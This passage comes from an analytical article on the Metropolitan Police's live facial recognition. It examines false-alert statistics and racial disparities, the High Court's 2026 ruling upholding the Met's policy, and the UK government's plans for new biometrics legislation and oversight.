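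The Commission's point mostly concerns correct alerts, because almost all the Met's alerts are correct. Between 11 September and 31 December 2024 the system produced 453 alerts, none of them false, so false matches cannot explain any over-representation of Black men among them. The software could in theory be better at spotting wanted people of one race than another, but the National Physical Laboratory had found no significant difference of that kind at a threshold of 0.6. The more likely explanations are who is on the watchlists and who walks past the cameras.

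The Met and Big Brother Watch explain the imbalance differently, and both could be right. According to South West Londoner, the Met's annual report attributes it to the force's focus on crime hotspots, which the Met says often overlap with deprived communities. An investigator at Big Brother Watch told the same outlet that the watchlists themselves disproportionately target ethnic minorities.

London's population is a reasonable comparison for showing which communities bear the effects of LFR, but a poor one for finding the cause of any disparity. If police are mostly looking for men, for instance, men of every ethnicity will be over-represented compared with Londoners as a whole. To find out whether the choice of location matters, one would compare the people who trigger alerts with the crowds the cameras scan. To judge whether the watchlists are fair, one would compare them with everyone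 who meets the policy's criteria.

Nobody has good figures on the ethnic makeup of the crowds that the cameras scan. London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025) found that more than half of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average, including Thornton Heath in Croydon, where the proportion was 40.1%. But residents are not the same as passers-by, and counting deployments gives each one equal weight even though some scan far more people than others. The Met's lead on LFR, Lindsey Chiswick, told the court that cameras in Thornton Heath scanned about nine faces a minute one day in September 2024, compared with 97 at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherds Bush that November.

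The Met's explanation also concedes that if the choice of hotspots leads police to stop more Black people, that is an effect of the Met's own decision. The decision may well be justified, because police have good reason to go where crime is high. But the equality duty requires the Met to consider that effect, and the law on indirect discrimination might require the Met to justify it.

### False alerts

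False alerts are a better test of the software, and they have become rare. The Met used a similarity threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, raised it to 0.62 for part of July and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. The 2024 and 2025 figures below are from Holgate and Farbey, and the 2026 figures are from the Met's deployment record.

| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.6, rising to 0.64 | One for every 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
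| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12, of which four led to no contact with police |
| 6 January to 7 September 2026 | 0.64 | 13 confirmed |

The higher threshold probably explains much of the improvement, although the Met also changed its policy and its locations over the same period. A higher threshold should also cause more missed matches, but deployment records cannot show how many, because police do not know which wanted people walked past unrecognised. The Met also lists some alerts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never checked the person's identity. If a few of those were mistakes, the actual number of false alerts would be slightly higher.

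The Met's annual report, published in October 2025, breaks down false alerts by ethnicity. There were ten from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Eight of the ten people were Black, as the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported. Police did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested nobody. Big Brother Watch called the racial imbalance "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

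Ten false alerts are enough to show that mistakes are rare. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate is probably between about five and 18 per three million faces. The ten alerts are also stronger evidence about race than the Met's reply suggests. If false alerts struck passers-by at random and a quarter of the crowd were Black, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about once in 2,400 tries. If the crowd were 40% Black, like the population of Thornton Heath, this would happen about once in 80. The result starts to look like chance only when the crowd is close to half Black. The Met may have run a different test, but in the statement the BBC quotes, it does not explain which groups it compared.

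This calculation does not prove that the software is biased. False alerts may not be independent, since a single watchlist photograph that resembles many people could cause several. If the watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black man in the crowd also has more potential lookalikes on it, and so a higher chance of causing a false alert. Ten cases are too few to separate that effect from a flaw in the software, or to show how large such a flaw might be.

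The same caution applies to claims that the system is fair. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes a British professor who called a small sample of false matches "a weak statistical basis to make universal claims". The Met could easily improve the evidence by adding the ethnicity of the people involved to its 2026 record, which already gives the location, watchlist size and number of false alerts for each deployment. Doing this for the 13 false alerts up to early September would more than double the sample.

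Correct alerts affect many more people than false ones. South West Londoner reports that 46% of alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. There were 1,010 arrests in all, which implies that more than 1,100 alerts did not lead to one. Some of those alerts involved people whom police were checking for compliance with court orders. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, the system produced 15 alerts, all correct, and police took no action in 12 cases. If Black men are over-represented in encounters like these, more accurate software will not change that, because the alerts already correctly identify people the police chose to look for.

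## The High Court's 2026 ruling and the move to legislation

On 21 April 2026, three months after a two-day hearing, the High Court dismissed the claim. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on the merits of LFR. The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use it, and nobody disputed that the 2024 policy was public and comprehensible. The court had only to decide whether the policy gave officers so much discretion that it lacked the quality of law, and the answer would be the same for the rights to privacy, free expression and free assembly.

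### Broad powers and arbitrary powers

Dan Squires, the claimants' barrister, had also represented Edward Bridges. He argued repeatedly that the policy gave officers too broad a discretion. Holgate and Farbey replied that the test is whether a power allows arbitrary decisions, and that a broad power does not necessarily do so. They relied on *Gallagher*, a 2019 Supreme Court case in which Lord Sumption wrote that only a proportionality test can determine how much discretion is too much. This ruled out much of what the claimants wanted to argue, because they had not argued proportionality.

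It also ruled out their expert evidence. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that the policy let officers put cameras in 85% of the Met's area, counting hotspots and the access routes around them. The Met objected that he had included back gardens and the River Thames. The Met estimated that the parts of hotspots where officers could physically set up cameras covered 7.6% of London. Utley then looked only at roads and paths and arrived at 62%.

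These last two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Utley's appears to be a share of London's road space and the Met's is a share of all its land and water. The two sides also disagreed about how much of London counts as a hotspot. Utley first put it at 47% and the Met at 25%. The policy's wording may explain some of that gap. A place qualifies if either its crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising is in the top quarter, and these two quarters could cover half the city if they didn't overlap.

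The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because they saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. The claimants had not challenged the Met's decision to use the top quarter rather than, say, the top tenth. The refusal follows from the test the judges applied, but it means they did not decide how much of London the cameras may reach. A court assessing proportionality would probably need to decide that.

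### Why the policy passed

Squires's most specific complaint was about the phrase "operational experience". Officers can identify a crime hotspot from crime data, intelligence "and/or" operational experience of future criminality, and he called the last of these opaque and subjective. The judges answered that the experience must support a definite conclusion, that the area meets the policy's top-quarter test. They also accepted the argument by the Met's barrister, Anya Proops, that the phrase refers to the force's collective knowledge of policing London. That distinguished it from the individual officer's hunch that had been enough for a search in *Gillan*.

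Anyone can check a claim about current crime against the recorded figures, which makes it hard for an officer to pick a place on a whim, but a forecast is harder to check. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes operational experience as applying "alongside crime data and intelligence reporting". Using them together would be a useful safeguard, but the policy's "and/or" allows officers to rely on experience alone, and the judgment does not require data as well.

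Squires mainly argued that the policy did not connect the people on a watchlist with the place where police looked for them, so the Met could look in north-east London for a man who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges found more of a connection than he suggested. Local suspects can go on the list only if their suspected offences match the main types of crime in the hotspot, and a similar rule applies to many people under court orders. Proops conceded there was no such link for people suspected of serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and offenders under multi-agency supervision.

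The judges did not think this made the policy arbitrary. They reasoned that if police could use a watchlist to find some people in the hotspot, adding others caused "no more or less intrusion" on the rights of innocent passers-by. This is true of the scanning, since the cameras scan everyone however long the list is, but less true of mistakes. Mistakes are now rare, but each extra name adds a possible lookalike, and the National Physical Laboratory found more false alerts with a longer list.

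The claimants also noticed that the Met's records listed watchlists of exactly the same size at different locations. The judges agreed that this was unlikely to be a coincidence and that the Met may have used the same list twice. If it reused one hotspot's list at another with different crime problems, the connection the judges had relied on would fail in practice. But the claimants had not made this part of their formal case, and the judges said it concerned how the Met applied its policy, which was not under challenge.

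The last safeguard was the rule that an authorising officer must find every deployment proportionate. Squires said this merely told officers to obey the law. The judges disagreed because the policy also explains how to make the decision. Officers must treat places such as clinics, schools, polling stations and places of worship as sensitive. The more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. Officers must apply in writing and include assessments of the effects on equality, data protection and the local community. A commander can stop the deployment at any time.

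This is somewhat circular, since a promise to act proportionately helped the policy pass a test that is not about proportionality. But officers must also consider a list of factors and keep a written record, so a court could later check how they reached a decision. The Supreme Court had found similar requirements important in *Roberts*. Holgate and Farbey did not examine whether officers had reached the right decisions.

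They also found it "telling" that Squires could not name a missing safeguard. In *Bridges* he had proposed several, including a rule that police could use LFR only where there was a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people they sought might be there. Neither court in that case thought the law required this rule.

### The answers to the Commission

The Commission had asked the High Court to treat LFR as more intrusive than the Court of Appeal had in 2020. The judges refused because, on the evidence before them, neither the technology "nor any other material factor" had changed significantly. LFR still worked in the same way and involved no physical contact.

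The Commission's stronger point was about how often police now use LFR. The judges did not discuss this separately, but they cited the Court of Appeal's view in *Bridges* that a negligible effect on each person does not gain weight because many people are affected. That reasoning works for thousands of people whom police scan once each, but less well for someone who works on a street where the cameras appear every week or two.

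The judges also based their view of LFR's intrusiveness on the Met's lack of interest in most of the people it scans, whereas phone tapping, for example, targets a particular person. In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal had counted much the same fact against LFR, as a reason to regard it as more intrusive than photography. The two views are compatible, because LFR can be more intrusive than a photograph and less intrusive than a phone tap. But the judges' point does little to answer the Commission's objection to mass surveillance, which is that LFR scans people whom police have no reason to look for.

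The judges said that the Commission's concerns about protests "may be important" but were outside the question they had to decide. The policy requires officers to consider whether LFR would discourage people from taking part, and the judges counted this as part of an effective safeguard. They did not rule on the Commission's view that police should need a stronger justification for using LFR at a demonstration.

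The Commission also warned that governments could use fast-developing AI to suppress dissent. The judges replied that they were concerned only with whether the policy was lawful now. For the same reason, they would not consider the possible effects of permanent cameras or of linking LFR to ordinary CCTV, and they called such effects speculation.

However, the Met had already been testing permanent cameras in Croydon since October 2025, three months before the hearing. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the six-month pilot led to 173 arrests, and overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of that fall was due to LFR. Someone could still challenge the Croydon cameras over how police use them in practice.

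The judges said that Angharad Davies's evidence for the Commission was not specific enough to give them a clear picture of what it had done and achieved. They recorded the Commission's statistics on faces scanned and watchlist sizes but drew no conclusions from them.

### What the court did not decide

The judgment does not establish that the Met's use of LFR is proportionate, in general or on any particular day. The judges also left discrimination largely unexamined. Squires suggested that the policy might lead the Met to use cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges said he had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk.

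The judges did accept that a policy with a discriminatory effect could lack the quality of law. A future claimant with better evidence could therefore raise discrimination under the same test that the Met passed in 2026. The press summary states this more narrowly, referring to a policy that would "authorise" discriminatory decisions, but only the judgment is authoritative.

The judges also did not find that the software was unbiased. They learned about the National Physical Laboratory's results from a Met witness, whose statement described the results as showing no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody challenged this description or directed the judges to the text of the report, in which the laboratory had found that, at lower thresholds than the Met uses, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people.

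The claimants did not argue that the Met had breached the public sector equality duty. The Court of Appeal's finding on that duty in *Bridges* was about South Wales Police, and the Met has done more than that force did. It commissioned the laboratory's test, wrote an equality impact assessment for the 2024 policy and requires an equality assessment before each deployment. The judges received the impact assessment but had no reason to examine its quality. A court hearing an equality claim would ask whether the Met had seriously considered how its choice of hotspots affects Black Londoners. Because the duty is continuing, the court could also ask what the Met did after learning that eight of the ten people in its false alerts were Black.

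Writing for Inforrm, William Page of Birmingham Law School criticised the case for being so narrow and called the failure to develop the equality argument a "missed opportunity". Under the policy, officers "should consider" whether a deployment will affect particular groups, but Page doubted that this would prevent racially discriminatory choices of location. He also pointed out that nobody had asked the court to consider whether the Met's use of LFR was necessary, or whether the force needed to look for people suspected of all the listed types of offence.

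The claimants had some reason to leave out proportionality. Bridges had lost on it, and a win on quality of law would have defeated the policy without an argument about how many criminals it catches. It is harder to understand why they left out the equality duty, since Bridges had won on it without proving that the software was biased.

The Met read its victory much more broadly. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the judgment confirmed that the force was using LFR "responsibly and with care" and had designed its approach with fairness and accuracy in mind. The judges found the policy's safeguards adequate but did not assess how the Met carries out deployments or whether the results are fair. Rowley also cited more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and support from about 80% of Londoners.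 Those figures are relevant to whether LFR is worth using, which the judges had said was not for them to decide.

### The appeal

On the day of the judgment, Big Brother Watch said it supported Thompson in seeking to appeal and asked the public to help pay for the appeal. He needs permission, and an appeal would ordinarily stay within the grounds argued in the High Court, so even if he won, the Court of Appeal would be unlikely to decide whether the Met had complied with the equality duty. The Commission would need permission to intervene again. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it would seek that permission or what it thinks of the ruling.

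Big Brother Watch also credited the litigation with improving the Met's rules. The 2024 policy dropped some broad watchlist categories, including "associates" of people already on a list. The Met had promised to take the claimants' arguments into account, so the group deserves some credit, but the force had decided to review its policy two months before the claimants issued their claim.

### The government's plan

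The Met kept expanding its use of the technology after the ruling. In June it announced it would use LFR and drones more, as Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reported. Rowley had urged ministers not to "over-regulate" such tools.

The government's consultation on a new legal framework closed on 12 February. The Home Office had planned to respond within 12 weeks but took almost nine months. Its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), appeared on 4 November. Ministers intend to ask Parliament for a law that gives police and other public bodies specific powers to use these technologies and specific obligations when they do. An independent oversight body would take over and expand the work of the existing regulators. The government would consult this body on a statutory code of practice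 for police, and businesses would get a separate code.

In 2020 the Commission asked for better law and independent scrutiny before police went any further. The plan offers both, but police will keep using LFR in the meantime, and the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans.

In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Commission can also go to court, but its compliance notices cover only the equality duty. The new body could act when a force broke rules written specifically for biometrics.

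The government also wants independent testing of all such technology for bias by age, gender and race. Forces would then have to obtain the kind of information South Wales Police lacked in *Bridges*. They would still need to examine their choice of locations and watchlists separately under the equality duty.

Another proposed rule would allow police to use LFR only when officers "believe wanted people could be present in an area". This resembles the safeguard that Squires proposed in *Bridges*, but its effect would depend heavily on the wording. By the Commission's figures, the Met finds about nine people from a list of more than 15,000 in a typical deployment. Almost any busy hotspot would qualify if officers only had to believe that somebody on the list could be nearby, but they would have to remove most of the names if they needed a reason to expect each person.

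William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which would be left to the code, which governments can usually change more easily. He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. He called for clear coordination with other regulators, presumably including the Commission.

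When Webster published his statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Eight days later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in facial recognition, and the committee will examine whether new technologies are delivering the benefits police expected.
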